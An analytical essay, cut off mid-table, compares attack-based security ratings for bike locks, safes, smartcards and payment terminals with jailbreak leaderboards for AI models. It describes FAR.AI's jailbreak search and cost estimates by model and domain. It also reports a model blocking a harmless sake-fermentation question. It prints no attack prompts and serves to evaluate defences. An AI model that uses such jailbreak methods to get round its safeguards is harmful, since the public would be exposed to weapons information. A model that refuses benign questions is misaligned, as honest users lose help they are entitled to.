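All of these attacks take fresh effort for each lock. Croppers also need new jaws after about 30 cuts, according to Reid. Kryptonite quoted £100 for a new set, so the jaws cost a little over £3 per lock, on top of the price of the croppers and the risk of arrest. In 2004 Kryptonite's customers discovered a much cheaper kind of attack.

That September, a cyclist posted a video online showing that the barrel of a cheap ballpoint pen could open a Kryptonite D-lock. A bicycle-shop employee demonstrated this for a reporter in five seconds, according to Freedom to Tinker's *Bike Lock Fiasco* (2004). The steel shackle's strength made no difference, because the weakness was in the tubular mechanism that took the key. Polgreen (2004), in *The Pen Is Mightier Than the Lock*, reported that most bicycle locks in use had this type of mechanism, whoever made them, as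 did many vending machines.

Security specialists call this a class break, which Schneier defines in *Class Breaks* as a vulnerability that breaks an entire class of systems, not just one. One clever person has to find it, and then others can repeat the attack with little skill. The cost of an attack therefore has two parts, discovery and each use. Publishing the discovery removes the first part for everyone else, and the second was already only the price of a pen.

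The class of vulnerable locks was slightly smaller than the headlines implied. Bicycle shops told Polgreen that Kryptonite locks made before 2002 seemed less susceptible. The Los Angeles Times (2004) reported that the company's most expensive "New York" lock already used a disc-style mechanism that a pen could not open. A class break can invalidate the ranking of locks as well as their rated minutes. A D-lock with a thick shackle and a tubular keyway became easier to open than a much weaker lock with a different kind of key.

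The discovery was also twelve years old. Chris Juden, technical officer of the cyclists' organisation CTC, had described it in the group's magazine in August 1992, and his source had warned lock suppliers earlier that year, according to BikeBiz. Some British distributors avoided tubular locks as a result. In BikeBiz's *What does Kryptonite Corp think about blogging*, Kryptonite's management said it had not known of the 1992 articles and added that the company had since changed hands.

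Oxford Products, another maker of tubular locks, said it had understood from the British test houses Thatcham and Sold Secure that the video was a hoax and that neither had managed to reproduce the technique. If so, professional testers failed to do what amateurs around the world were doing at home. But the claim comes from BikeBiz's report of a statement to a motorcycle magazine, and Oxford had an interest in sharing the blame.

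Kryptonite first offered upgrades only for certain locks bought since September 2002, as CNN/Money's *Kryptonite scrambles to find solution* (2004) reported. Within a week it instead offered a free exchange for all its tubular locks, which meant shipping a new lock to each customer who asked. Its parent company put the cost at about $10 million, according to BikeBiz.

Thefts appear to have risen far less than the publicity did. Asked in early 2005 how many customers had claimed for a bicycle stolen with a pen, Kryptonite's manager told BikeBiz there had been "some increase, but not a huge leap". This is one company's impression, without figures, but it is compatible with a trade-press article quoted in the comments at Freedom to Tinker, which said that most thieves still preferred force, such as prising locks open with car jacks.

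### What do thieves really use?

Whether any of these trials matters to a cyclist depends on which attacks thieves use. Bikeoff's *Cutting* (2008), from a design research centre in London, lists tin-snips, bolt cutters, hacksaws and angle grinders, but doesn't estimate how often thieves use each. Police forces told road.cc that they almost never hear of thieves picking bicycle locks. road.cc's sources named bolt cutters and grinders as the usual tools.

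The 2007 television programme filmed real thieves, who carried light tools. The bait bicycles all had cable locks, as The Best Bike Lock points out, and the thieves cut these with basic wire cutters. BikeBiz suggested that the light tools perhaps proved that heavy locks foil 99 percent of thieves, but the film can't show what these thieves would have done about a chain.

Kryptonite said that in two years it had received no British claims for property stolen while locked with its New York Fahgettaboudit chain, one of the chains that Almax had cut. This is some evidence that thieves rarely brought 42-inch croppers to bicycle racks. But Kryptonite didn't disclose how many chains were eligible for claims, and the count would miss owners who never registered or who claimed on ordinary insurance instead.

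In a French study that Reid cites, 20% of stolen bicycles had no lock, and 90% of the locked ones had a lock that was easy to cut. So only about 8% of the stolen bicycles had a stronger lock.

That sounds like strong evidence for buying a better lock, but it depends on how many of the bicycles that thieves left alone had weak locks too. Suppose a share *p* of all locked bicycles has easily cut locks. The theft rate for those bicycles, divided by the rate for bicycles with stronger locks, is

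9 × (1 − *p*) / *p*

If *p* is 60%, a bicycle with a weak lock is six times as likely to be stolen as one with a stronger lock. If *p* is 90%, the two are equally likely to be stolen, and the stronger locks have made no measurable difference. Reid's summary doesn't include *p* or divide the stronger locks by grade.

Police totals are no substitute. Forces in England and Wales recorded 113,206 bicycle thefts in 2005–06, while the insurer Halifax put the true number at 440,000 a year. Victims often don't report a theft because they think the police aren't interested, and forces record the same kind of theft in different ways, as Bikeoff found. road.cc cites a lower figure of 77,148 reported thefts for 2024, but none of these counts is broken down by lock.

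No published study appears to test whether bicycles with Gold locks are stolen less often than bicycles with Silver ones, or whether Diamond improves on Gold. Insurers are best placed to find out, since they presumably check the lock's grade when a customer makes a claim. But their own rules put Gold locks on more expensive bicycles, which are more attractive to thieves, so a raw comparison could make Gold look useless even if it worked well. To compare the grades fairly, insurers would need data on bicycles of similar value, parked in similar places, with different grades of lock.

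## Have ratings for safes, doors and payment terminals done better?

Testers of safes, doors and smartcards also grade products by attacking them, and some have tried to improve on a bare time limit. ESSA's *Classification concepts in Burglary Standardization* (2020), a European trade association's comparison of more than 50 burglary standards, explains why minutes alone are a poor measure. A minute with a screwdriver counts the same as a minute with a heavy tool that might set off an alarm. Time also doesn't reflect how many discs or drill bits the attacker wears out. And because the laboratory uses the fastest tool allowed, a customer who only needs protection from crowbars has to pay for protection from every other permitted tool.

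### UL: minutes of net working time

American safe ratings are the closest to a plain time limit. TL-15 and TL-30 are classes in UL 687, a standard from the testing organisation Underwriters Laboratories. "TL" stands for "tool", and the retailer Safe & Vault Store explains that the number is how many minutes the safe must resist attack, counting only the time testers spend working on it. According to Security Safe Store's *Burglary Rating Classification*, the testers succeed if they open the door or cut a hole of six square inches through the door or front face.

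According to UL's (2009) list of classes, testers attack only the door and front of a TL-15 or TL-30 safe. They also attack the body for classes whose names end in "X6". A TL-30 rating therefore doesn't cover an attack in which a thief turns the safe round and cuts through its side.

UL 608, UL's standard for vault doors, avoids one fault of the bicycle grades. Testers use the same tools for every class, and the time a door must resist them rises from 15 minutes for Class M to two hours for Class 3, so the minutes form a single scale. In UL's standard for cash machines, time alone doesn't distinguish the two levels. Both require 15 minutes, but the tool lists differ, and ESSA says Level 2 is at least four times as secure as Level 1, though it doesn't explain how it arrived at that figure.

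### LPS 1175: tools and minutes stated separately

BRE Global's *LPS 1175* (2020), the British standard for doors, shutters, fences and similar products, includes the attackers' tools in the grade. In a rating such as C5, the letter, from A to H, gives the tool kit and the number of attackers. The number gives the minimum delay in minutes (1, 3, 5, 10, 15 or 20).

Before 2019, LPS 1175 had a single scale of eight ratings, in which better tools usually came with more minutes, as they do between Sold Secure's Bronze and Gold. Security Magazine's *The Thinking Behind Recent Changes in LPS 1175* explains that buyers can now specify tools and minutes separately. A buyer who wanted five minutes of delay used to have to buy rating 3, which is now C5. That buyer can now ask for A5 if the likely intruder carries only small, easily concealed tools, or D5 if the intruder may bring a grinder.

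The published tool lists are specific. Kit B includes bolt cutters up to 350 mm long, kit C up to 400 mm and kit D up to 500 mm, so readers can tell that a D rating is no evidence of resistance to the 36-inch (914 mm) croppers that Reid's helpers used on bicycle chains. Kit D also includes a 12-volt grinder with three 100 mm discs, but the list doesn't specify the disc material, which may have mattered for the OnGuard lock.

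The testers must choose the methods they expect to work fastest using the tools in the kit, and they may experiment first. They have limits on both working time, which counts only the time spent using a tool on the product, and total test time, which also includes rests, tool changes and inspections. For a five-minute rating, they have five minutes of working time within a total of 20 minutes.

Because the standard rates tools and time separately, some products can't be ranked against each other. D10 is better than C5, but whether B10 is better than D3 depends on the attacker's tools and time. Separate ratings seem less misleading than a single scale, which hides that dependence. The standard also leaves out explosives, chemicals, vehicles and climbing over a fence, so even the highest rating, H20, shows resistance only to the kinds of attack it covers, as with any test based on a fixed list.

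### EN 1143-1: minutes weighted by tool

The European safe standard, EN 1143-1, combines time and tools into one number. Standards Malaysia's *Secure storage units* (2014) reproduces the 2012 edition, whose formula for each attack is

*V* = (*t* × *c*) + *BV*

Here *V* is the result in resistance units, *t* is the total working time in minutes, *c* is the highest coefficient of any tool used, and *BV* is the sum of the tools' "basic values". The coefficient runs from 5 to 35 units a minute and represents noise, smoke and anything else that makes detection more likely. The basic value is a fixed amount for how hard a tool is to obtain, carry and use. The formula is therefore an attempt to measure something close to the full burden on the attacker.

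Suppose a tester takes four minutes to make a hand-sized hole in a safe with an electric hammer, which has a coefficient of 10 and a basic value of 25. Under the European formula, the score is (4 × 10) + 25 = 65, ignoring small additions for bits and blades. A small hand saw has a coefficient of 5 and a basic value of 0, so 13 minutes of sawing would also score 65. A rating based only on time would make the hammer look much more effective, but the formula treats the two attacks as equally demanding for a burglar.

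The grade depends on the lowest score the testers can find. Grade II requires 50 units for a hand-sized hole and 80 for full access, and Grade III requires 80 and 120. A safe whose lowest score for a hand-sized hole is 65 would therefore meet that part of Grade II but not of Grade III. The scale goes up to Grade X, which requires 900 and 1,350 units.

The formula can overstate the difficulty of an attack that mixes quiet and loud tools, because it applies the highest coefficient to the whole working time. Ten quiet minutes with the saw and one loud minute with the hammer score (11 × 10) + 25 = 135, but applying each tool's own coefficient to its own minutes would give 85. A real burglar could do the quiet work first and make noise only at the end, so 85 may be more accurate. The difference is enough to move the safe from Grade III to Grade IV for that hole.

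The weights are also judgements. ESSA admits that choosing them is subjective, that committees have to compromise, and that the values need rechecking every few years because the risks change. It still considers this approach the closest to reality, but it bases that claim on the design of the formula. Its comparison contains no burglary statistics to show that higher-grade safes suffer fewer successful attacks.

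The committee behind the standard extends it when criminals adopt new methods. The 2012 edition added a test for gas explosions in cash machines, and EVS's *Secure storage units* (2019) lists the edition that replaced it. But the gas and explosives tests are optional and have their own markings, so an ordinary grade is no evidence of resistance to either. The main test also forbids lock picking. The standard instead requires a separately graded lock, which at least makes someone responsible for the kind of weakness that let people open Kryptonite's D-locks with a pen.

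### Common Criteria: points for skill, knowledge and equipment

Smartcard evaluators go further and score the attacker's whole effort. They work under the Common Criteria, an international framework for evaluating the security of computer products. *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), published by the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, lists the points for time, expertise, knowledge of the design, access to sample cards and equipment. Evaluators can add points for special test samples that an ordinary attacker could not get.

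They score each attack twice, once for finding it and once for repeating it on another card with the first attacker's instructions. Thiebeauld (2015) gives an example in which an attacker extracts a secret key by statistical analysis:

| Factor | Finding the attack | Repeating it |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Under a month: 3 | Under a day: 3 |
| Expertise | Expert: 5 | Proficient: 2 |
| Knowledge of the design | Critical: 6 | Public: 0 |
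| Sample cards | Fewer than 10: 0 | Fewer than 10: 0 |
| Equipment | Specialised: 3 | Specialised: 4 |
| Total | 17 | 9 |

The evaluators add the two totals to get 26. In ENISA's current table, 25 to 30 points means the card resists attackers of "moderate" potential, and a "high" rating requires at least 31. If this were the easiest attack on the card, it would fall five points short of "high".

Scoring discovery separately clearly improves on a lock grade, because it records how much easier an attack becomes once somebody publishes it. But the final rating adds the two numbers together, which loses the distinction. If the attack in the table became public, a later attacker would face only the nine points in the right-hand column. In principle, a card could reach 31 points on discovery alone. ENISA's guidance awards no points for repetition when the first attack reveals a master key that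 every card shares, so a "high" card could take almost no effort to attack from the second attempt onwards. GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry body that sets standards for secure chips, notes in slides for attack experts that the general Common Criteria method scores attacks differently from the smartcard one, and describes the scaling of attacks on connected devices as "catastrophic".

The scheme has better ways of keeping up to date than the other ratings. ENISA's document includes a catalogue of attacks that evaluators must consider. Experts from chip makers, laboratories and certification bodies review it as methods improve. The catalogue is explicitly not exhaustive, and laboratories are supposed to look for new attacks and variants. A new kind of attack earns points for the time and expertise needed to develop it, but evaluators stop counting those points after a date that the certification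 body chooses. An unchanged card can therefore score lower in a later evaluation, as it should when attacks get easier.

Revision is slow, though. ENISA dates the first version of the document to October 2022 and the second to February 2025, and the second still needed formal adoption by the European Commission when ENISA published it. Certificates under the EU scheme normally last up to five years, so a certificate can remain valid after the version of the attack list it was based on has been replaced.

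ENISA also acknowledges that evaluators are unlikely to spend more than three months attacking a card, so they have to estimate how long a slower attack would take. They may do this only if their measurements support the estimate. Estimating is a better use of limited testing time than just recording that the card survived, but it works only for attacks they have already identified.

### Delay is useful only if somebody responds

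All the physical ratings measure delay, and delay doesn't stop a determined attacker by itself. It gives somebody else time to act. If *D* is the time an attack takes, the defender can interrupt it only when

*D* > time to detect the attack + time to react

Suppose a guard arrives nine minutes into a burglary, eight minutes after the alarm goes off. A door that lasts five or eight minutes fails, one that lasts ten works, and one that lasts 20 only adds a margin of safety. Whether a door's rating is high enough therefore depends on how soon the alarm goes off and how quickly the guard responds. ESSA describes customers choosing a product by the "intervention time" of their alarm system, and the Singapore Police Force's *Guidelines on Forced Entry Protection* describes a higher rating as better at delaying intruders until security staff arrive.

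An owner can also add delay by layering barriers. BRE Global considers two F5 barriers, one behind the other, a more likely way to get ten minutes against kit F than a single F10 product. This helps the guard only if the alarm is on the outer barrier, because with an alarm on the inner one, the first five minutes pass before anybody knows about the attack.

A safe in a building meets the condition fairly easily. Safes of Grade III and above must have a hole for an alarm cable or a way of adding a connection later, and the tools with high coefficients are the ones most likely to get a burglar noticed. Laboratory times are also cautious in one respect, because testers study the drawings and practise, while a burglar usually gets one try. ESSA says laboratory testers are usually several times faster than real burglars.

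An attack on a bicycle locked in the street may go undetected for a whole working day. No lock lasts that long, so an extra two minutes of resistance matters only if a passer-by intervenes or the thief loses patience. Five minutes of resistance, even when accurately rated, is therefore less useful in a bicycle lock than in a safe with an alarm.

Banks can also respond to attacks on smartcards by cancelling a card, much as an AI company can ban an account or patch a flaw. ENISA compares two cases. If a card contains only its own keys and the operator blocks it within days of its being reported lost, an attack that takes a week is useless. If the card contains keys that the whole system shares, an attack may be worthwhile even if it takes a year. Whether a chip is secure therefore depends on the system that uses it as well as on its resistance in the laboratory.

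### The $25,000 requirement and the paperclip

A certificate can also state the attack cost directly, but a well-known British case shows that this doesn't guarantee accuracy either. In *Thinking inside the box*, Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson (2008) examined the Ingenico i3300 and the Dione Xtreme, two of the most widely used terminals in the UK for inserting a payment card and typing a PIN. The Cambridge researchers bought theirs online for under $20 each.

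Both terminals had passed an evaluation by the card company Visa, which required them to meet at least one of four conditions:

- Defeating the tamper detection would cost over $25,000 per terminal.
- The terminal would detect the insertion of a device for stealing PINs.
- Inserting such a device would take more than ten hours.
- Inserting it would cost over $25,000.

The researchers found that neither terminal met any of them. They could intercept card details and PINs, which passed unencrypted between the card and the terminal. They said they had needed "a bent paperclip, a needle, a short length of wire and some creative thinking". Fitting the wire took minutes with some practice.

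That list leaves out the circuit board and laptop that recorded the data, and the researchers' skill and time, and they don't give a total cost. But much of the missing expense went into discovering the attack, which only has to be done once, while Visa's first condition concerns the cost of attacking each terminal. Even with generous allowances for the rest, the attack costs far less than $25,000. It also worked outside the laboratory, when the researchers tapped a terminal in a London shop for the BBC programme *Newsnight*. With the consent of the shopkeeper and a journalist, they obtained the journalist's card details and PIN.

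Unlike the tools that broke most of Reid's Gold locks, the Cambridge attack was within the certificate's scope, because Visa's requirement covered any device for stealing PINs. Either the evaluators missed the attack or they badly overestimated its cost. More detailed points or weights wouldn't have helped, because evaluators can only score attacks that someone has thought of.

The individual protections mostly worked as their designers intended. The terminals protected the banks' and merchants' secret keys fairly well but left the customer's PIN exposed. Drimer and colleagues attribute this to a payment system so complicated that no designer had a short description of what each part was supposed to protect. They also doubt that any cheap, compact terminal could have met the requirement. If they are right, the laboratories were being asked to certify that terminals met a requirement that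 no such terminal could meet.

Detection was also poor. A hidden tap leaves few signs, and according to the researchers, banks typically told customers who complained of fraud that they were mistaken or lying. Requiring that an attack take ten hours does little good if nobody believes the customers who notice the theft.

APACS, the trade association of British banks, replied that tampering was harder than the researchers described, that criminals had simpler methods, and that the number of compromised terminals was "minimal". It declined to withdraw the devices. The researchers answered that defendants in two criminal cases then under way were accused of stealing eight-figure sums. Neither side published figures that settled how common terminal tampering was.

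The Ingenico terminal had never been certified under the Common Criteria, so the case is not quite a failure of the Common Criteria themselves. APACS had described the terminal as "Common Criteria Evaluated" on the basis of a secret report from a laboratory that it refused to name. GCHQ, the intelligence agency that oversaw official certification in Britain, explained that this was not certification, which would have required official oversight and a public report. Few shopkeepers could have known the difference, and Drimer and colleagues blame GCHQ for letting others use the Common Criteria name.

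### Who pays the tester?

Drimer and colleagues think the deeper problem is economic. The manufacturer chooses the laboratory and pays it, as lock makers pay Sold Secure. Manufacturers prefer the cheapest and most lenient laboratory, so laboratories that compete for customers have a reason to become less strict. The people who depend on the result have no say. Merchants bought terminals from a list that the banks had approved, but the terminals were meant to protect cardholders, who could end up paying for the fraud.

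Makers of weak products also have the most to gain from a badge, because they need to reassure buyers, while makers with strong reputations can sell without one. A strict test keeps weak products out, but a lax one lets them through, so the badge attracts the very products that buyers should avoid. Economists call this adverse selection. Benjamin Edelman found this pattern among websites in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (2009). Sites with a seal from TRUSTe, then the best-known certifier, were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without one. A competing seal with somewhat stricter requirements did better, so the cause seems to be lax checking more than certification itself.

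The usual reply is that a laboratory depends on its reputation and would lose its accreditation if it passed bad products. GCHQ made a version of this argument, saying that its direct involvement in each official certification countered any race to the bottom. Other schemes have similar checks. The European safe standard recommends that laboratories hold accreditation under ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing laboratories, and take part in cooperative tests. BRE Global, which belongs to a charity, audits manufacturers periodically and may retest their products. For smartcards, the developer can challenge the laboratory's score, and the certification body decides if they can't agree.

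These checks probably help, but they depend on people discovering mistakes and punishing them. A safe maker's insurer is likely to hear about a burglary and to care which grade the safe had. APACS kept the name of the payment terminal laboratory secret, so the laboratory's reputation could not suffer. Drimer and colleagues also wrote that the agencies responsible for licensing laboratories appeared never to have revoked a licence, perhaps for fear of damaging confidence in the whole system.

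Their remedy resembles Schechter's standing reward, except in who pays. Anyone who found a vulnerability in a certified product and disclosed it responsibly would receive $10,000 or $100,000, depending on the level of the evaluation. The certification body that had licensed the laboratory would pay, which would give it a financial reason to get rid of careless testers.

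## What do today's jailbreak grades measure?

FAR.AI's AI Security Leaderboard is the closest thing AI has to a lock grade. Lock makers choose whether to enter Sold Secure's test and pay for it, but FAR.AI picked the models itself and attacked them through the developers' ordinary programming interfaces. In July 2026 it published results for Claude Fable 5 from Anthropic, GPT-5.6 Sol from OpenAI, Gemini 3.1 Pro from Google DeepMind and Grok 4.5 from SpaceXAI.

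FAR.AI left open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, out of the first version while it works out a fair standard for them. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, FAR.AI's head, Adam Gleave, said his team tests every leading open-weight release and has never needed more than a few hours to break one. A buyer should therefore treat the missing grade as a sign that the model is probably easy to break.

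### How FAR.AI tests a model

FAR.AI's tool list contains 67 jailbreak techniques: 23 ways of presenting the harmful request, 21 additions that make a model more likely to comply, 17 changes to the form of the text or image, and 6 scripted follow-up messages. The team took most of them from published research, code repositories and online forums, then adapted them because developers patch the exact prompts that circulate in public. According to Gleave, few of the techniques work alone, so FAR.AI tests combinations. The list allows more than 100 million of them.

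The team tried 1,500 combinations, 1,000 drawn at random and 500 that one experienced red-teamer put together from techniques that tend to work in practice. The full set has 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half are technical questions with little legitimate use, and outside experts reviewed these. The other half openly state a harmful aim.

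Trying every combination on every request would have taken 2.16 million attempts for the four models, so FAR.AI filtered the combinations in three stages, separately for each model and domain:

1. Each combination gets eight requests and must succeed on at least four.
2. The survivors get 24 new requests and must succeed on at least half.
3. Those still left get all 72 requests. A combination that succeeds on at least 75% of them, or 54, counts as a universal jailbreak.

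This filter probably rejects few real universal jailbreaks. A combination that works on exactly 75% of requests has about a 97% chance of passing the first stage and an even higher chance of passing the second.

The marking is a bigger source of error. An AI model, GPT-5.4-mini, judged whether each response complied with the request, was relevant and contained enough of the harmful details. FAR.AI's staff then marked 600 responses. Timm and colleagues report that, compared with the staff's marks, the automatic marking wrongly counted 2.3% of the failures as successes and missed 23.6% of the successes. If those misses were spread evenly across responses, a combination would have to work on about 98% of requests to score 75%. The real threshold is probably higher than the stated one, and the published counts of jailbreaks are probably too low.

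The marking also doesn't check whether a harmful answer is correct. Jailbreaking can make a model less accurate, but Gleave described conflicting evidence about how much. One group measured a fall in accuracy of up to 92% in a model trained to refuse mathematics questions, while more recent work by Anthropic researchers found almost no loss in newer models. FAR.AI's view that nobody should rely on wrong answers for protection seems right, but its figures still measure the cost of getting a detailed answer, not a working weapon.

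### The dollar formula

FAR.AI publishes two kinds of dollar figure. The $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro are simple averages: what the team spent on random search, divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. But an attacker needs only one jailbreak, and ten minor variations on one idea are not ten separate weaknesses. Timm and colleagues therefore also use a more careful formula for each model and domain. With its standard settings, it comes to

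cost = *c* × (8 + 95*s*) × (*n* / *W*) × *R*

The formula assumes an attacker who goes through the combinations in random order, tries each on eight requests and drops it unless at least four succeed. The attacker gives the survivors a full test and stops at the first one that passes.

- *c* is the average price of one attempt, at the developer's rates for using the model.
- 8 + 95*s* is the average number of attempts per combination. Each one needs eight attempts for the quick screen, and a share *s* of them pass and need another 95. Timm and colleagues chose the total of 103 so that the full test could tell a success rate of 85% from one of 75% with reasonable confidence.
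- *n* / *W* is the number of combinations the attacker can expect to go through, where *n* is the number in the sample and *W* is the number expected to pass both tests.
- *R* is 1 if the successful combinations are all different, and rises as they become more alike.

Suppose an attempt costs two cents, one combination in ten passes the screen, and one in 50 passes both tests. Each combination then takes an average of 17.5 attempts, which cost 35 cents. The attacker expects to try 50 combinations, for a total of $17.50. If the successes overlap enough to make *R* equal to 2, the expected total is $35.

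Timm and colleagues label a result Weak if it is under $500, Moderate from $500 to $5,000, and Strong above that.

| Model | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $102 | >$14,200 | $136 | $164 | $206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $307 | >$14,200 | $393 | $316 | $581 |
| Claude Fable 5 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 |
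| GPT-5.6 Sol | >$14,200 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 |

The two calculations give different answers about where Grok is weakest. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, which uses simple averages, a cyber jailbreak costs $24, less than in any other domain. By the formula, cyber is the most expensive of the four domains in which FAR.AI broke Grok. Near-duplicate jailbreaks are a likely reason. If most of the cyber successes were versions of one idea, they would lower the average, but the formula would discount them. The $58 jailbreaks had to work in only one domain, and none worked in biology, so the announcement overstates the result when it says that $58 was enough to get harmful information from Grok in every domain.

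The bands also depend on how efficiently the attacker spends money. Timm and colleagues also priced attacks by someone who skips the quick screen and gives every combination the full test. Grok's chemical figure rises from $102 to $719, and Gemini's cyber figure from $581 to $6,200. All eight exact figures in the table move up one band, from Weak to Moderate or from Moderate to Strong, even though the safeguards are the same. The order of the models doesn't change.

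### Is biology really better protected?

Grok and Gemini resisted every combination in biology but did badly everywhere else. Some of this difference could be due to the marking, which missed a third of the real successes in biology, more than in any other domain. If those misses were spread evenly, even a combination that always worked would score only about 67%, below the 75% bar. They can't be spread quite that evenly, because the red-teamer's combinations produced ten universal biology jailbreaks against the older Grok 4.3. Still, the bar may have been harder to reach in biology than elsewhere.

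Other evidence suggests that most of the difference is real. When FAR.AI sent the requests without any jailbreak, Grok's and Gemini's systems blocked more than 80% of the biology requests but almost none of the explosives requests before the model produced an answer. Davies reported that jailbreaks for biological misuse took five hours to find, compared with ten minutes for other harmful content. Gleave attributes the difference to developers starting with biology, where their early voluntary commitments were concentrated, and to good safeguards taking about a year to build. A single grade for all of Grok or Gemini would hide this difference.

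### What does "over $14,200" mean?

FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak in 12 of the table's 20 cells. The formula doesn't work for those cells because *W* is close to zero, so Timm and colleagues used the rule of three, a statistical shortcut. If none of *n* random trials succeeds, one can be 95% confident that the true success rate is below 3/*n*. For 1,000 random combinations that is 0.3%, so an attacker drawing from the same pool would need to test at least 333 combinations on average. The cost of testing them is the minimum estimate for the cost of an attack.

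This makes good use of a test that found no jailbreaks, but the result is a minimum for the *average* cost. Timm and colleagues say they are 95% confident that an attacker "will have to spend at least" that much, which is too strong because some attackers will be lucky. If exactly 0.3% of the combinations work and the average cost is $14,200, one in ten attackers would find a jailbreak after spending about $1,500, and half would within about $9,800.

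The minimum also applies only to FAR.AI's pool of combinations. The team found no universal jailbreak in the older GPT-5.5 either, using random or expert combinations, but the UK AI Security Institute had found one within six hours in April 2026, according to CNAS. Even at $500 an hour, six hours of one expert's time would cost $3,000. OpenAI may have fixed that jailbreak before FAR.AI tested the model around the end of June, and the institute may have had more people, better access or a looser definition of "universal". Still, the comparison suggests experts using their own methods can spend far less than someone searching FAR.AI's pool at random. FAR.AI also left out adaptive attacks, which tend to do better against strong models. Gleave thinks a determined expert could break OpenAI's and Anthropic's models within weeks.

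All 12 cells have the same figure, which is odd because the price of an attempt depends on what the developer charges and how long the answers are, and four models are unlikely to match on both in every domain. FAR.AI seems to have calculated one ceiling and used it wherever it found nothing, but Timm and colleagues don't explain the choice. The shared figure doesn't help a buyer choose between Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

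The $14,200 figure may also be too high for the attacker it is supposed to describe. It is the same whether or not the attacker uses the quick screen, although screening makes the exact figures in the table about five to eleven times smaller. Without a screen, 333 combinations take about 34,000 attempts, or 41 cents per attempt. With a screen, a combination that fails it takes only eight attempts. If nearly all of them failed, as one would expect with a model that resisted everything, the same price per attempt would give a minimum of about $1,100, which is in the Moderate band. FAR.AI may have had a good reason for using the higher figure, and this reconstruction doesn't change the finding that both models resisted all 1,500 combinations. But it suggests that "Strong" is a poor label for a result that might only support "at least Moderate".

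### What difference does an expert make?

The red-teamer who assembled the 500 expert combinations used the same 67 techniques as the random search, but left out those that rarely help.

| Model | Random combinations that were universal jailbreaks | Expert combinations that were universal jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 of 1,000 (6.3%) | 385 of 500 (77%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 of 1,000 (1.8%) | 231 of 500 (46%) |
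| Claude Fable 5 | 0 of 1,000 | 0 of 500 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 of 1,000 | 0 of 500 |

Expertise multiplied the success rate by 12 against Grok and by 26 against Gemini. The choice of model mattered less, since random combinations were only 3.5 times as likely to work on Grok as on Gemini. If expert combinations cost the same to test as random ones, the average price of a jailbreak would fall from $58 to about $5 for Grok and from $278 to about $11 for Gemini. The real saving would be smaller, because more of the expert's combinations reach the expensive later stages and the expert has to be paid.

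The rank order changed much less than the prices. Timm and colleagues compared average success rates across ten combinations of model (Grok or Gemini) and domain. Random and expert attacks ranked these combinations in nearly the same order, with a Spearman correlation of 0.93, where 1 would mean identical orders. The expert mostly had more success with weak spots that random search had already found. The gap between the models narrowed under expert attack, though, with Grok only 1.7 times as easy to jailbreak as Gemini.

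This agreement is good evidence that the order doesn't depend on the attacker's skill. It is weaker evidence that the order would hold against new techniques, because both searches used the same tool list. The August ranking by F5 (2026), a security company, adds some independent support, since it also had Fable 5 at the top and Grok 4.5 at the bottom.

### A pass mark based on what competitors do

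To pass FAR.AI's Minimal Standard, the pass-or-fail version of the test, safeguards must be good enough that nobody can easily find a reliable jailbreak built from the listed techniques. The standard sets no dollar threshold. Competitors already use defences such as filters on requests and answers, and monitors that read a model's reasoning before it replies.

Basing the bar on existing products makes it hard for a developer to call it unrealistic. But the bar then depends on how good the best developers' safeguards are, not on how much resistance would stop a terrorist or a criminal. A poorly protected model could pass if every developer had weak safeguards, and a well-protected one could fail as defences improve. FAR.AI plans to revise both the standard and its list of techniques, so a claim to have passed needs to include the version, which is currently 1.0.

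The result also applies to only one version of a model. Grok 4.5 eliminated the ten biology jailbreaks that the expert had found in Grok 4.3, but it had at least as many jailbreaks as Grok 4.3 in the other four domains. FAR.AI says it will add major new models as developers release them. Until it does, the July grade for an older model is not a reliable guide to its successor.

The test also doesn't penalise a developer for blocking legitimate requests, so a system that refused everything would get a perfect result on the leaderboard. When FAR.AI sent its harmful requests without a jailbreak, Fable 5's system blocked all of them before the model answered. GPT-5.6 Sol's system blocked few of the chemical requests at that stage, but the model itself refused the rest. Both approaches earned the same grade, though they may feel very different to an honest user. Gleave said that when he asked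 Fable 5 how sake is fermented, it treated this as a biology question and passed him to a weaker model.

### MLCommons: how much worse does a model get?

MLCommons grades how often a model gives an acceptable answer, not what it costs to get a harmful one. Its AILuminate jailbreak benchmark, published as version 0.5, uses five grade bands and reports a figure called the Resilience Gap:

Resilience Gap = acceptable answers without an attack (%) − acceptable answers under attack (%)

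MLCommons calculates this for each type of hazard and overall. It uses the same automatic marking and grade bands with and without the attacks, so any difference should come from the attacks.

A model with a small gap between its normal score and its score under attack can still be insecure. Suppose one model gives acceptable answers 99% of the time normally and 85% of the time under attack, while another goes from 80% to 75%. The second model's gap is 5 points, compared with 14 for the first, but it gives more harmful answers in both conditions. Buyers who care about attacks need the score under attack first. The gap is more useful to developers, who can use it to tell whether a model's normal good behaviour holds under attack.

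Neither figure can easily be converted into the cost of an attack. If 10% of a model's answers under attack are harmful, an attacker might be able to get a harmful answer to any question in about ten tries. Or the model might always give harmful answers to a tenth of the questions and never to the rest, in which case more tries wouldn't help an attacker whose question was among the rest.

### Counting the computing power

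*Risk Under Pressure* avoids some of this ambiguity by measuring an attack's computation in floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. A model with *N* parameters needs about 2*N* operations for each token, or short piece of text, that it reads or writes, so *L* tokens take about 2*NL*. The total includes the operations used by the target and by any other AI model that helps with the attack. It doesn't depend on the speed of the attacker's computer, as time does, or on a developer's prices, as dollar cost does.

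The researchers tested ten small models that anyone can run, the largest with eight billion parameters, on 200 harmful requests. They gave each attack up to ten steps per request. Their main measure is the average computation used per request by the time the attack has succeeded on half of the requests. FAR.AI instead measures the cost of finding one jailbreak that works on most harmful requests in a domain.

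One comparison is between Qwen3-4B, a model from the Chinese developer Alibaba, and a version with extra safety training. The figures are in trillions of operations:

| Attack | Ordinary version | Version with extra safety training |
|---|---|---|
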